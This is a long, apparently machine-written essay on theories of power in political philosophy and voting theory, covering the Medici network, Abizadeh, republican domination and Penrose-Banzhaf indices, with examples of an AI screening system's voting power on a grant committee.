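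Suppose a small kingdom has a ruler, a secretary, a northern minister, a southern minister and a provincial governor. The governor writes to both ministers, both ministers write to the secretary, and only the secretary speaks to the ruler. The ministers do not speak to each other. The secretary's score depends on the six pairs that the other four people form. Every shortest path to the ruler from the governor or either minister runs through the secretary, which gives three points. The ministers can reach each other by equally short paths through the secretary or the governor, which adds half a point. The governor has direct ties to both ministers, so the remaining two pairs add nothing. The secretary scores 3.5 out of a possible 6.

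Now suppose that the ruler starts meeting the northern minister in person, and nothing else changes.

| | Original score | Score after the new tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0 | 0 |
| Secretary | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Northern minister | 1 | 1.5 |
| Southern minister | 1 | 0.5 |
| Governor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The secretary's score falls by more than half without the secretary doing anything or changing. The calculation does not depend on what anyone wants, and neither do voting-power indices, which count how often a member's vote could decide a result.

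Betweenness measures control over what passes between others, which is the power of Schmitt's antechamber. It leaves out the ruler's power to make decisions and dismiss the secretary. The ruler scores zero because no messages pass through the ruler on their way to anyone else. The measure also assumes that messages take the shortest route and that every pair has equal reason to communicate. It ignores what the messages contain, so a secretary who carries only greetings would score as highly as one who carries state papers.

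### The Medici

*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) uses network analysis to explain how Cosimo de' Medici took control of Florence in 1434. Cosimo held public office only for short terms and rarely gave speeches. Petitioners usually left with little more than a promise to look into their request. Yet foreign princes bypassed the city's officials and went to his house to settle international affairs.

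Padgett and Ansell used the ties among 92 leading families, taken from a history by Dale Kent, to study why some backed the Medici and others backed their opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs. They grouped families that had similar marriage and economic ties to families outside the group. Of the families in the groups around the Medici, 93 per cent joined the Medici party, while 59 per cent of the other families joined the oligarchs. Wealth does not explain the split, since the median wealth in 1427 was 20,874 florins for Medici families and 21,053 for oligarch families.

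Members of the Medici party had ties to the Medici but few to one another or to the rest of the elite. Padgett and Ansell compared the party with the oligarchs using Linton Freeman's measure of how far the highest betweenness score in a network exceeds the others. The measure is 1 when a single centre lies between all the others and 0 when everyone scores the same. In the small kingdom, it is 0.48 before the ruler begins meeting the northern minister and 0.15 afterwards. In Padgett and Ansell's comparison, it was 0.362 for marriages among Medici families and 0.184 among oligarchs. For economic ties, it was 0.429 and 0.198.

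The Medici also kept their supporters apart. They married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families near home. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within their own quarter, compared with 59 per cent of their economic ties. The old and new families despised each other and seldom met, so they could not easily have combined against the Medici.

The oligarchs had many more ties among themselves, but this made it harder for them to act together. In September 1434 their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his allies to bring their troops to a square and seize the government. Only some of them came, and while he sent for more, others changed their minds and left. The Medici's supporters assembled at once, even though Cosimo and his brother were in exile in Venice. The network worked without either brother in the city, though they had been sending secret instructions.

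Padgett and Ansell do not believe Cosimo planned any of this at the start. After a revolt by wool workers in 1378, the families that regained control refused to marry into families that had sympathised with the rebels, including the Medici. The excluded families had to seek marriages with one another across the city. Then the wars of 1424 to 1433 brought ruinous taxes, and the oligarchs tried to push more of the burden onto the newer families, who could turn only to the Medici. Cosimo's enemies had therefore created much of his network before he understood what he could do with it. The first evidence of the Medici coordinating to manipulate elections dates from 1427, and Padgett and Ansell think Cosimo did not intend to take over the state until the very end, when the only alternative was exile.

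*Betweenness Centrality*, a short teaching text, summarises the study by saying that the Medici became central to Florentine politics by accident, because they were outcasts. This is fair to the network's origins but understates what Cosimo learned. By the early 1430s, all the new Medici marriages in the data were with families in Santo Spirito, a quarter that the oligarchs had neglected. *Structure, psychology, power* says that position determines a person's capacity for power, but that exercising it requires the goal of making people do what they do not want to do. This fits the later years of the Medici network but is too strict as a general rule, because the secretary who sorts petitions alphabetically has no such goal, and the petitions at the bottom still go unread.

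The evidence for the wheel is weaker than it looks from the figures. Kent identified the Medici's supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, and the oligarchs from lists of people whom the Medici later exiled. Supporters who had little direct contact with the family were less likely to appear in her list, so the party may look more centralised than it was. Florentine fathers also arranged marriages partly as political alliances, so partisanship could have caused some of these ties. The main rival explanation, that the Medici bank bought the family its power, does not fit the history well either, because the Alberti had been the pope's bankers before the Medici and the oligarchs had banished them.

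### When a position carries no power

A critic may object that every outcome has some structure behind it, so appealing to structure explains nothing. Guzzini similarly worries that theorists overload the concept of power when they keep widening it. He proposes to reserve "power" for agents and to use "governance" for effects that come from no agent in particular. On this usage, the Bundesbank still had power over Britain, although it did not intend to use it, while much of what Foucault described would count as governance. The distinction seems sensible for anyone who wants to know whether the occupant of a particular place in a structure has power.

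Many facts could count against a claim that a position carries power, so the critic's charge fails. If the minister would make the same decisions whatever the secretary put in the box, the secretary's position carries no power over those decisions, however close it is to the minister. Every verdict in a court may reach the public through the usher who reads it out, but the judge would correct him if he changed a word, so his position gives him no power over the verdict.

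A position may also carry little power because people can bypass it. If the secretary holds back a report and the minister gets it from someone else the next morning, the secretary has caused only a short delay. A map of who speaks to whom can suggest that such routes exist, but only a case in which the secretary holds something back will show whether anyone uses them. Replacing the occupant helps to separate the power of the position from that of the person. If a charming secretary retires and nobody listens to her successor, much of the power was probably hers rather than the position's.

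Lindblom's claim can be tested in a similar way. If councils drop plans because they fear that employers will leave, they should be more cautious with a tannery, which can move, than with a quarry of the same size, which cannot. A researcher who allowed for lobbying and found no difference between tannery towns and quarry towns would have good reason to doubt that the fear of departure explains much. Such comparisons rarely give a clear result because, as Guzzini observes, it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. But will-based accounts have the same difficulty, since Dahl's formula also requires a probability for what B would have done if A had not acted.

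These checks do not rule out the sieve, since a different mesh would let different stones through. A positional theorist can reply that gravel has no options for a sieve to change, whereas the petitioner has plans that depend on what the secretary does. The secretary's desk also matters only because other people send papers to it and act on what comes out. On this view, power requires people who are affected by a position and people who maintain it, but it still requires nothing of the occupant. The view therefore has trouble with a locked gate across a public path, which changes what walkers can do and stays there because someone maintains it. A theorist who does not want to say that the gate has power over the walkers will probably say that the power belongs to whoever can unlock it, but then the holder of power must be someone who can choose.

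## Accounts that combine position with the holder's will

On some accounts, power comes from a position, but only someone with preferences or a will can have it, such as the person who keeps the key to a gate. Abizadeh argues that some people get what they favour because of their position, without doing anything. Republican theorists, who define freedom as having no master, argue that a slave-owner has power even over a slave he would never think of harming.

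### Luck and the ability to respond

Barry and Dowding say that people who benefit without acting are lucky rather than powerful. Lukes and Haglund report that Dowding proposed distinguishing luck from power by whether people can respond when someone challenges their interests. Suppose two villages are equally quiet because planes from a nearby airport take off in the other direction. When the airport plans a new runway, one village hires lawyers and stops it, while the other has no money and no friends on the council. Both villages had been lucky, but the first also had power because it could defend its interests.

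For Dowding, a person's power depends on the resources they can use against opposition. In an interview with Zan Boag, he suggested that stubbornness is a resource for a bullied child, because the bully may give up on a victim who never gives way. He also warned against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them. Tenants, for example, may fail to get their roof repaired because each waits for someone else to organise the complaint.

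Lukes and Haglund reply that such failures often result from other people's power. American employers who fire workers for organising a union face only mild penalties, for example, so organising is riskier than it would be under stricter laws. This is a good reason to look beyond the tenants' or workers' own failure to organise. But it doesn't show that someone who benefits without doing anything has power, a claim that Barry and Dowding reject and Abizadeh defends.

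### The welcome, intentional action and linkage tests

Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, starts from the idea that an agent's power is the capacity to obtain what the agent might want, so causing something to happen is not by itself an exercise of power. A man who takes out his wallet to give alms and attracts a thief has helped cause the robbery without exercising any power. If he were a police officer trying to catch a known mugger, he would have exercised power by doing the same thing.

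Unlike the almsgiver, the officer welcomes the robbery. Abizadeh turns this difference into a welcome test with two versions. After the event, the test is whether the agent favoured the outcome. Before the event, it is whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he had it, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to. Someone can therefore pass the test applied before the event without currently wanting anything the power could bring.

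Agential power has to pass two further tests. The intentional action test requires the agent to bring about the outcome through intentional action. The linkage test requires the agent's favourable attitude towards the outcome to help explain the intention behind that action. The simplest way to pass the linkage test is to intend the outcome, but Abizadeh thinks there are others. He imagines a film mogul who coerces women into sex, and whose colleagues become so afraid of him that they defer to his artistic judgement. The mogul does not intend this deference, but he prefers it, and this preference is part of a more general wish to subordinate women, which explains why he acts as he does. He therefore exercises power in bringing the deference about. He also brings about his own arrest, but not through an exercise of power, because he neither intends nor favours it.

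Officials who do not care about results are a harder case. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant who aims only to carry out his religious adviser's directives. The tyrant is indifferent to his subjects, although their well-being depends entirely on what he does. It would be absurd to say that he has no power over them. Abizadeh argues that the tyrant favours both acting as he does and his actions taking effect. The consequences for his subjects are part of this package, and his attitude to the package explains his intention. The same reasoning applies to a senior civil servant who cares only about following correct procedure.

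It also lets Abizadeh answer an objection that Lukes and Haglund make to Barry and Dowding. Lukes and Haglund argue that describing judicial power as the ability to get what one wants is misleading, because a judge's personal wants should be irrelevant when the judge sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt. Abizadeh can reply that the judge at least wants the ruling to take effect.

But some officials do not even want their own actions to be effective. Suppose a court clerk stamps eviction orders because she would otherwise lose her job, and always hopes that the bailiffs will misplace the paper. She favours neither the evictions nor the effectiveness of her stamp, so by the linkage test she exercises no power when a family has to leave. A colleague who stamps the same form and takes pride in an efficient office does exercise power. Abizadeh could reply that both clerks have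 the same power, since either could hold up an eviction by refusing to stamp, and that they differ only in whether they exercise it. That seems right, but then, as with the village doctor, the ability to choose matters more than a clerk's attitude to the result.

The tyrant's adviser also has power by these tests, though Abizadeh says little about him. If the adviser wanted lower taxes, he would only have to direct the tyrant to lower them. If he took all his directives from a sacred calendar and never thought about taxes, he would resemble the civil servant, and his power over the kingdom would be just as great. An adviser can therefore be very powerful without wanting anything for himself or for the people his advice affects, but on Abizadeh's account he must be capable of favouring one outcome over another.

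### The godfather's henchmen

Abizadeh's main argument against Barry and Dowding concerns people who get their way without acting. In his central example, a police officer is building a case against a mafia godfather, who knows nothing about it. The godfather's henchmen know what he would want and kill the officer without telling him. The godfather did nothing, so he has no agential power under the intentional action test. Yet the murder serves his aims, and the henchmen would have acted differently if his aims had been different. Abizadeh calls this elicitory power. When someone has it because of a social position, he calls it structural power. This use of the phrase is narrower than most because it excludes anything the person gets by acting intentionally.

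Abizadeh answers the objection that the godfather has only ordinary agential power at one remove, because his henchmen fear what he would do to them if they failed him. He argues that a vengeful godfather who could no longer punish anyone would get the same obedience as long as his men did not know. He then gives cases in which the men have no fear of punishment. In one, the godfather is a figurehead who everyone knows cannot retaliate, but the gang would fall to its rivals if its members worked at cross purposes, so they coordinate by doing what he would want. In another, he is old and bedridden and the rivals are gone, but his men go on serving him because they can no longer imagine living any other way.

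The old godfather is a serious problem for Barry, who would have to call him merely lucky. His men would stop killing if he wanted them to, so anyone who hoped to stop the killings would have good reason to try to change his mind. If a concept of power is meant partly to identify the people worth persuading or bribing, he should count as powerful.

In the more ordinary case of the capitalist giant, a government keeps corporate taxes low because the owner of a huge corporation would otherwise move it elsewhere. This is the mechanism Lindblom described. Abizadeh uses the case to show that elicitory power does not have to depend on the holder's past actions. The owner does not need to build a reputation by making threats, because the government can infer what he wants from the kind of business he owns.

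### The immobile little capitalist

Abizadeh then changes the example so that the owner's preferences have no effect. A man who owns a small business would like low taxes, but family responsibilities tie him to the area and he would stay whatever the rate. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other small-business owners would leave if taxes rose. Abizadeh holds that the man who would stay has structural power too, although nothing about him helps to keep taxes low.

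His reason is that the tax rate would still follow the owner's preferences if they changed. Suppose that small businesses came to depend on highly skilled workers, and that only higher taxes could pay for the necessary schools. The small owners would now prefer higher taxes, the government would raise them to keep the mobile owners from leaving, and the immobile owner would again get what he wanted. Abizadeh contrasts this owner with someone who has clean water for life from a system that needs no maintenance. She benefits because she always gets the water she wants, but she has no power over what the system supplies, since it would go on supplying water even if she came to prefer kombucha.

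This part of the theory is the most open to doubt, and Abizadeh accepts that it is perhaps the most controversial. Whether the immobile owner passes the welcome test depends on why his preferences change. Suppose he alone comes to want higher taxes, to repair his daughter's school. He will not get them, so he fails the test. He passes only when something changes the mobile owners' minds along with his. If their preferences changed and his did not, he would have no way of keeping taxes low, so he also fails Dowding's test of being able to respond to a challenge.

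Abizadeh supports his view by combining two claims he has already defended. The godfather case shows that power can work without intentional action, and other cases show that it can work without causing anything. For example, a farmer with a rainmaking machine intends to use it if the day stays dry. It rains, so she leaves the machine idle, but she has still ensured that her fields get water. He concludes that there is no reason to deny that power can work without action and without causing anything at the same time.

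The combination leaves out whether what an agent wants can affect what happens. It can for the godfather and the farmer, even if events make this unnecessary. If the godfather had wanted the officer spared, his men would have spared him, and if the clouds had failed, the farmer would have turned on her machine. But what the immobile owner wants cannot affect the tax rate.

Counting him as powerful would also make many people powerful merely because they are typical. A radio listener whose age and background give her the same tastes as most of the audience will keep hearing music she likes, even as those tastes change, because stations play what the majority likes. Being typical is an advantage, but it is hard to see what calling it power adds. Abizadeh himself suspects that it would be out of place to resent someone whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences. Barry and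 Dowding therefore seem right about the immobile owner and wrong about the old godfather.

### The kindly master

Republican theorists consider power from the perspective of the person subject to it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea of domination to the Romans, for whom a slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master, however much freedom the master allowed. One person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person dominates someone by having the power to interfere more or less at will. In Pettit's example, staff can say what they like at election time only because their employer, who could fire them for their political statements, permits it.

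The kindly master is the standard example. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, note that slave-owners in the American South and husbands in the nineteenth century often had mixed feelings about their position, and that not all of them benefited from it overall. Their slaves and wives were still dominated, because they could do as they liked only while the master or husband remained well disposed. Domination therefore doesn't require a wish to interfere or to dominate. It also depends on many people besides the dominator. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped maintain slavery, and employers who would not hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands.

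Pettit requires the dominator to be aware of the power, because he thinks someone who does not know he has the means to interfere is not really able to do so. This makes domination narrower than elicitory power in one respect. Abizadeh describes a charismatic prophet whose admirers carry out her wishes before she is conscious of having them. If they drove a family out of the village because they sensed she disliked the family, she would have elicited the expulsion. On Pettit's account, however, she would not have dominated the family unless she knew what she could make her followers do.

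Frank Lovett's version defines the role of the will more precisely. In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) hold that one person dominates another if he is able to thwart the other's choice on purpose and too little constrains that ability. They explain this with a simple game that can represent an employee who wants to attend a union meeting. Attending is worth 2 to her if her employer leaves her alone and 0 if he has arranged to punish her for it, while staying at home is worth 1, so she will attend unless he intervenes. Her absence adds v to the employer's payoff and intervening reduces it by c, so he will intervene only if v is at least c.

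Suppose c is 1. An employer who doesn't mind her going has a v of 0 and leaves her alone. If v were 5, he would intervene, she would stay at home, and he would be 4 better off. Both employers have the same ability to keep her away, because v describes only what the employer wants. She is therefore as unfree under the tolerant employer as under the hostile one. Now suppose a new law punishes such intimidation with a long prison sentence, which raises c to 1,000. Only an employer with an extraordinary obsession would still intervene. Ingham and Lovett think it is usually reasonable to ignore the possibility of such preferences, so the law constrains the employer's ability enough to end the domination.

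Deciding which preferences to ignore is difficult. A saintly master may be no more likely to turn cruel than an ordinary employer is to accept years in prison to keep someone from a meeting. Republicans insist that the master's possible cruelty counts however improbable it is, so they need some other reason to discount what the employer might do. A reasonable answer is that the law would deter almost anyone who took over the employer's job, whereas the slave's only protection is his particular master's character.

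### Whether a mugger dominates

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) argues that republicans face a dilemma if domination depends on what someone could do. If a mugger in a park dominates everyone he could shoot, he dominates even a sunbather who has not noticed him, and the account covers too many people. If he dominates only the person he is pointing his gun at, the example already involves interference, because pointing a gun at someone is interference. But republicans introduced the idea of domination to describe a power that need not be used.

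Gädeke's solution is to restrict domination to power that social norms and practices create. A rapist in a society that takes rape seriously depends on nobody coming along to stop him. In a society where people treat a woman's refusal as part of flirting and courts almost never convict, he can count on getting away with it whoever comes along. Whether they welcome or resent it, men in such a society hold a position of power over women, and no man can give it up simply by behaving well. Other people maintain that position by acting on the norms or quietly accepting them.

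On this view, an ordinary mugger threatens everyone in the park but dominates nobody. If society tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women he has noticed but not the men, because the authorities would punish him for robbing a man. Gädeke adds that a woman who lives and works only with other women still suffers "systemic" domination, because sexist norms limit her standing even if no particular man is in a position to interfere with her. She does not conclude that the system itself has power, because the norms persist through the actions of countless people.

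Pettit disagrees, arguing that the mugger does dominate, by taking advantage of a passing opportunity. Gädeke's account better explains why arresting one mugger deals with the problem in one society and barely reduces it in another. It is less convincing about the person at gunpoint, who for those few minutes depends on someone else's will as completely as any slave does. A long kidnapping is an even harder case for the account. Gädeke suggests asking why the neighbours noticed nothing and the police did not respond, but the answer may be that the kidnapper hid the victim well. Social norms seem to explain why much domination lasts and whom it affects, but they need not be part of what domination is.

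### Groups that could attack but do not want to

Republicans hold that a master's goodwill does not make his slave free. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that if this is true, a group's goodwill cannot make him free either. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one master is ready to attack and the other two are benevolent, the slave is at the mercy of those two, because he would lose his safety if either changed their mind. If all three are benevolent, two would have to change their minds to endanger him, but he still depends on their goodwill and has reason to ingratiate himself with them. Since everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces, Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in the republican sense, not even kings and generals.

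The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection. As Pettit quotes him, he asks whether you would suffer encroachment if "every other will" willed it, and answers that you quite plausibly would. If the mere possibility of encroachment is enough for domination, nobody can escape domination.

A republican might say that A dominates B only if A's change of mind would be enough to bring about interference, with everyone else's will held fixed. None of the three benevolent masters would then dominate the slave. But Simpson points out that by this standard holidaymakers on a beach lack the power to save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, since none of them could do it alone. Republicans also need to recognise powers that people have only together, because they rely on the state to protect citizens from one another and on the people to resist the state if it becomes oppressive. If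 the people can jointly overpower a government, they can surely overpower any one citizen, and if they can't, the government dominates them all.

Lovett and Pettit reply that not every collection of people who could form a group has the abilities that the group would have. For it to have them, according to Ingham and Lovett, its members must be people who would actually coordinate if each of them cared enough about the aim. Strangers in a restaurant might all want a newcomer to leave and still do nothing, because none of them knows what the others want or is willing to go first. Citizens facing a government can sometimes overcome these obstacles. If it cancels an election, for example, they all learn at the same moment that it is time to protest.

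In his 2026 paper, Pettit distinguishes between cases where it is possible *for* an agent to interfere and cases where it is only possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Only an agent that already exists can dominate. He imagines someone walking into a café full of hostile racists. They dominate the newcomer if each of them knows that the others would support an insult or an order to get out. If they are equally hostile but each thinks he is the only one, they do not yet have power as a group. Kolodny objects that their ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that they are likely to discover their power. Pettit accepts that they may well discover it, but says this shows only that domination is likely to arise.

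The reply works well against the claim that any large crowd dominates everyone near it, but small groups are more difficult. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the caste once called untouchable, drawing water from a village well where upper-caste villagers would once have lynched him for it. The villagers have all sincerely rejected the caste system. But Ingham and Lovett's test depends on what would happen if they became hostile again, and a few men standing beside a well can organise an attack in seconds. Unless the police or courts would deter them, the test seems to imply that these well-meaning villagers dominate him.

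A republican could accept this and say that it is why the man needs legal protection as well as his neighbours' good opinion. Pettit might instead deny that the neighbours dominate him, because none of them expects the others to join an attack. But the man's freedom would then depend on what his neighbours believe about one another, and it is hard to see why those beliefs can make him free if a master's goodwill cannot.

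Kolodny proposes worrying less about domination than about subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit reads him as requiring that the stronger person exercise or endorse the greater power, or that the weaker one submit to it. This avoids Simpson's problem, because a crowd does not subordinate someone merely by being able to attack them. But the proposal depends much more on attitudes. If a master sincerely disowned his power and his slave refused to defer to him, the subordination might end even though the law still allowed the master to sell the slave. The slave would have good reason to consider that legal power the more serious problem.

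### Preferences and a will

Abizadeh's account requires the holder of power to be capable of preferences. These can be unconscious or hypothetical, and the holder need not act on them, but something must count as the holder favouring one outcome over another. He describes preferences as evaluative states that respond to a person's judgement, which is why he thinks we can hold people responsible for what they elicit as well as for what they do. A sieve has no preferences that an outcome could follow, and it is doubtful that a classifier of grant proposals has any.

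For republicans, a dominator need not want to interfere, or want anything from the person subject to its power, but it must be an agent that could interfere if its will changed. Pettit also requires the agent to know that it could interfere. The agent need not be human, since states and companies can dominate. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representation of them. Some agents make new plans as situations arise, while simpler ones only choose among plans they already have. His example of the simpler kind is a team of lifesavers hired by a council and given a set plan for each type of emergency. They, too, would dominate the people on the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

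## Whether power can be measured without knowing what anyone wants

Abizadeh asks what the holder of power favours, and republicans ask what a dominator could do if its will changed. Voting theorists have a measure of power that depends on neither answer. The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, in a paper on how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, recount that hardly anyone noticed the paper, and that the American lawyer John Banzhaf devised much the same measure in the 1960s while criticising weighted voting.

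A participant is critical when changing its vote alone would change the outcome. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the probability that a participant is critical when everyone else votes yes or no at random, each with probability 1/2 and independently of the rest. With n participants, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely ways, so the measure is

ψ = (ways the others can vote that leave the participant critical) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

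### A gate and an override

Suppose the foundation decides that an application succeeds only if the AI system passes it and at least two of the three committee members approve it. The members can vote in eight ways. All three approve in one of these, and exactly two approve in three. The AI is critical in these four cases, because the application succeeds if the AI passes it and fails if it does not. The AI therefore scores 4/8, or 1/2.

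Ruth is one of the members. The AI and her two colleagues can also vote in eight ways. Her vote matters only if the AI and exactly one colleague vote yes, which happens in two of the eight. She scores 2/8, or 1/4, and so does each of her colleagues.

If a unanimous committee can override the AI's rejection, an application succeeds when all three members say yes, whatever the AI does. The AI is then critical only when exactly two members say yes, and its score falls to 3/8. Ruth is still critical in her two earlier cases. She is also critical when the AI says no and both her colleagues say yes, because her vote completes the override, so she scores 3/8 as well. Any three yes votes out of four are now enough, so the rule treats the AI the same as a member.

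The sociologist James Coleman divided this kind of power into the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. The power to prevent action is the probability that a participant is critical given that the group approves something. Under the first rule, four of the sixteen ways the four participants can vote lead to approval, and the AI could have blocked all four by changing its vote, so its power to prevent is 1. The other twelve lead to rejection, and the AI could have reversed only four of them, so its power to initiate is 1/3. The override reduces these figures to 3/5 and 3/11. A gatekeeper's power under the first rule is therefore mainly a veto, and the override makes it possible for that veto to fail.

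Real participants do not decide by coin toss. If the Barcelona foundation's three screening models count as one participant, that participant's score is the probability that two reviewers deciding by coin toss would both confirm a flag, which is 1/4. In the 2023 call, the real reviewers confirmed about 64 per cent of the flags. Part of the gap presumably exists because the flagged proposals were weaker than average.

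Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, defend assuming random votes as a way to study a voting rule on its own, because governments change and a constitution should not depend on what its current members prefer. To measure a member's actual power, a researcher must add information about preferences and alliances, and can then compare the result with the score from the rule alone.

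### Voters and machine parts

Napel and Widgrén (2005) note in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure coincides with the Birnbaum index, which rates how much a machine's reliability depends on one of its parts. They find this surprising, given Weber's definition of power. According to *Component Importance* (2016), engineers use such measures to rank a system's parts by their influence on its performance and to find its weak points.

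PTC's *Birnbaum Importance*, a page from a software company's manual, gives an example that fits a machine that fails if either of its two parts fails. Part A fails with probability 0.1 and part B with probability 0.2. If A fails, the machine fails with probability 1. If A works, the machine fails only if B does, which has probability 0.2. A's importance is the difference, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which depends on B's chance of failing but not on A's. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the special case in which every other part works half the time.

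A defender of a will-based account could take this as a refutation. A fuse whose failure stops a lift has a high score, but nobody thinks the fuse has power over the passengers. Napel and Widgrén themselves point out that people, unlike the parts of a vacuum cleaner, anticipate what others will do and know that others are anticipating them. A measure that leaves out this difference may seem to omit what makes power social.

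A defender of a positional account could welcome the fact that the same formula applies to fuses and committees. If power comes from a place in a structure, a measure of it should give the same result whatever occupies that place. The formula's usefulness for fuses is also no reason to reject it for committees, just as the use of averages for rainfall is no reason to reject them for income.

The second reply seems right about the formula, but it does not settle whether the power belongs to the AI or to the people who installed it. The score measures how much depends on the AI's place in the decision flow, and it would be the same if a person, a coin or a fuse occupied that place.

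### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two things that people have tried to measure as voting power. One is influence, a voter's ability to affect whether a proposal passes. The other is a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, such as the ministries in a coalition government. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is a measure of influence. The best-known measure of a voter's expected share is the one that the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. It also has an equivalent in engineering, according to *Reliability importance measures of the components in a system based on semivalues* (2002).

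One way to calculate the Shapley-Shubik index is to imagine the participants joining in a random order and credit whoever turns a losing group into a winning one. Under the foundation's first rule, the AI does this whenever it joins third or fourth, which is half the time. The three members share the other half equally, so the AI gets 1/2 and each member gets 1/6. These figures are shares of a prize, so they add up to 1, while the corresponding Penrose-Banzhaf scores add up to 5/4.

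In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover shows why shares are a poor guide to influence. In a group of seven that needs unanimity, a member's vote decides the outcome only if the other six all say yes, which has probability 1/64. If the group decides by majority instead, the probability is 20/64, or 5/16. Each member's share is one seventh under both rules, but each has twenty times as much influence under majority rule.

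Someone who confuses a member's share of the total with the member's probability of being critical can misjudge what happens when an AI joins a committee. Suppose the three members used to decide alone and had to be unanimous. Each was critical with probability 1/4 and had a third of the total. If the foundation gives the AI a fourth vote and requires three of the four votes, each member's share drops to a quarter, as if the AI had taken power from them. But each member is now critical with probability 3/8. The members have gained influence because the old rule let any one of them block the other two. Felsenthal and Machover use the same pair of voting rules to warn against comparing shares when the total changes.

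The prize notion also depends on wants. People bargain over shares because they want them, and they need binding agreements to secure them. An AI system that wants nothing has no reason to bargain, so on this notion it hardly makes sense to ask how much power it has. The influence notion requires only that something counts as the system's vote. It applies even to secret ballots, where nobody could check whether a bargain had been kept.

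Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick", but, as Felsenthal and Machover point out, he then proposed a measure of decisiveness that equals half the Penrose-Banzhaf score when votes are random. He defined success as luck plus decisiveness. Under the foundation's first rule, the outcome matches the AI's verdict three quarters of the time. A participant with no influence would match the outcome half the time, so luck accounts for one half and decisiveness for the remaining quarter. Barry set out to measure how much trying helps people get what they want, but his calculation uses only votes, so it works equally well for a voter that has no wants.

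### The dispute over preferences

In the 1990s, some political scientists objected that measures like Penrose's ignore what voters want. Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed an alternative, the strategic power index, which gives an actor more power the closer outcomes come, on average, to what the actor prefers. Napel and Widgrén reply with a story about a group of boys in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2003). The leader proposes what to do each afternoon and the others vote on it. The leader's little brother comes along and has no say, but his tastes are similar to the leader's. Because he usually likes what the group does, the index ranks him above the boys who vote, although he is only lucky.

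Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, went further and argued that an actor's preferences have no place in any measure of that actor's power. They define power as a generic "ability to affect outcomes" and locate it in the game form, which specifies the actions available to each actor and the outcome of each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. The introduction to Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004), which includes the article as a chapter, gives the example of a slave whose wishes always match his master's. He gets everything he wants but may have no power.

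Braham and Holler's main example is a Robinson Crusoe with a solar-powered computer that holds *Treasure Island* and a Wagner opera. He loathes Wagner and will never play the opera, but he is able to, since he only has to press a button. Similarly, salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the US Congress can override a veto even if the president never uses one. Braham and Holler would take the opera off Robinson's list of options if he had a phobia so severe that he could not choose it, but not if he merely disliked it, however strongly.

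This argument supports the positional account because, if an actor's preferences are irrelevant to its power, an AI's lack of preferences cannot lower its power score. But it also creates a problem for that account, because Braham and Holler assume that an actor is free to choose any option on its list. A classifier that always gives the same score to the same text has only one option for each application, much like Robinson with his phobia. The two possible verdicts belong to the AI's position in the process, where a different system could have given the other one. On Braham and Holler's own definition, then, the power score describes what the position can do, and the classifier that fills it may have little or no ability.

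Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns outcomes and not how much anyone enjoys them, but they reply that other people's preferences determine which outcomes an actor can affect. What Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what the American government was prepared to let him have. If everyone else is certain to respond in the same way whatever an actor does, the options the actor formally has make no difference.

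They also deny that there is a clear line between what people cannot do and what they will not do. One person avoids a lift because she is claustrophobic and another because she likes exercise, but there are cases in between, since strong dislike shades into phobia. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains. Power also comes in degrees, just as some salts dissolve more readily than others, so a measure has to do more than establish that an ability exists.

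Braham and Holler disagree with Napel and Widgrén less than their titles suggest. Braham and Holler exclude the preferences of the actor whose power they are measuring, and in a footnote they leave the role of other people's preferences for another occasion. Most of Napel and Widgrén's argument is about those other people's preferences. They disagree about cases where others respond to what they think an actor wants, as Washington did with Gaddafi. Napel and Widgrén conclude that in such cases the actor's own preferences must enter the measure. But Washington responded to what it believed Gaddafi would do, and a belief about what an actor will do need not be about what the actor wants. If committee members learn that a scoring system nearly always rejects unusual projects, they may start to ignore those rejections, whether or not the system has any preference about such projects.

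Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) later defended the strategic index in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*. They rejected the search for one true meaning of power and asked why anyone should care about an action that an actor could take but never rationally would. In their example, three legislators vote in turn on a rise in their own pay. Each wants the rise but would like to be seen voting against it. The first can safely vote no, because the other two will then vote yes to save the rise. A measure that ignored the order of voting would rate all three as equally powerful.

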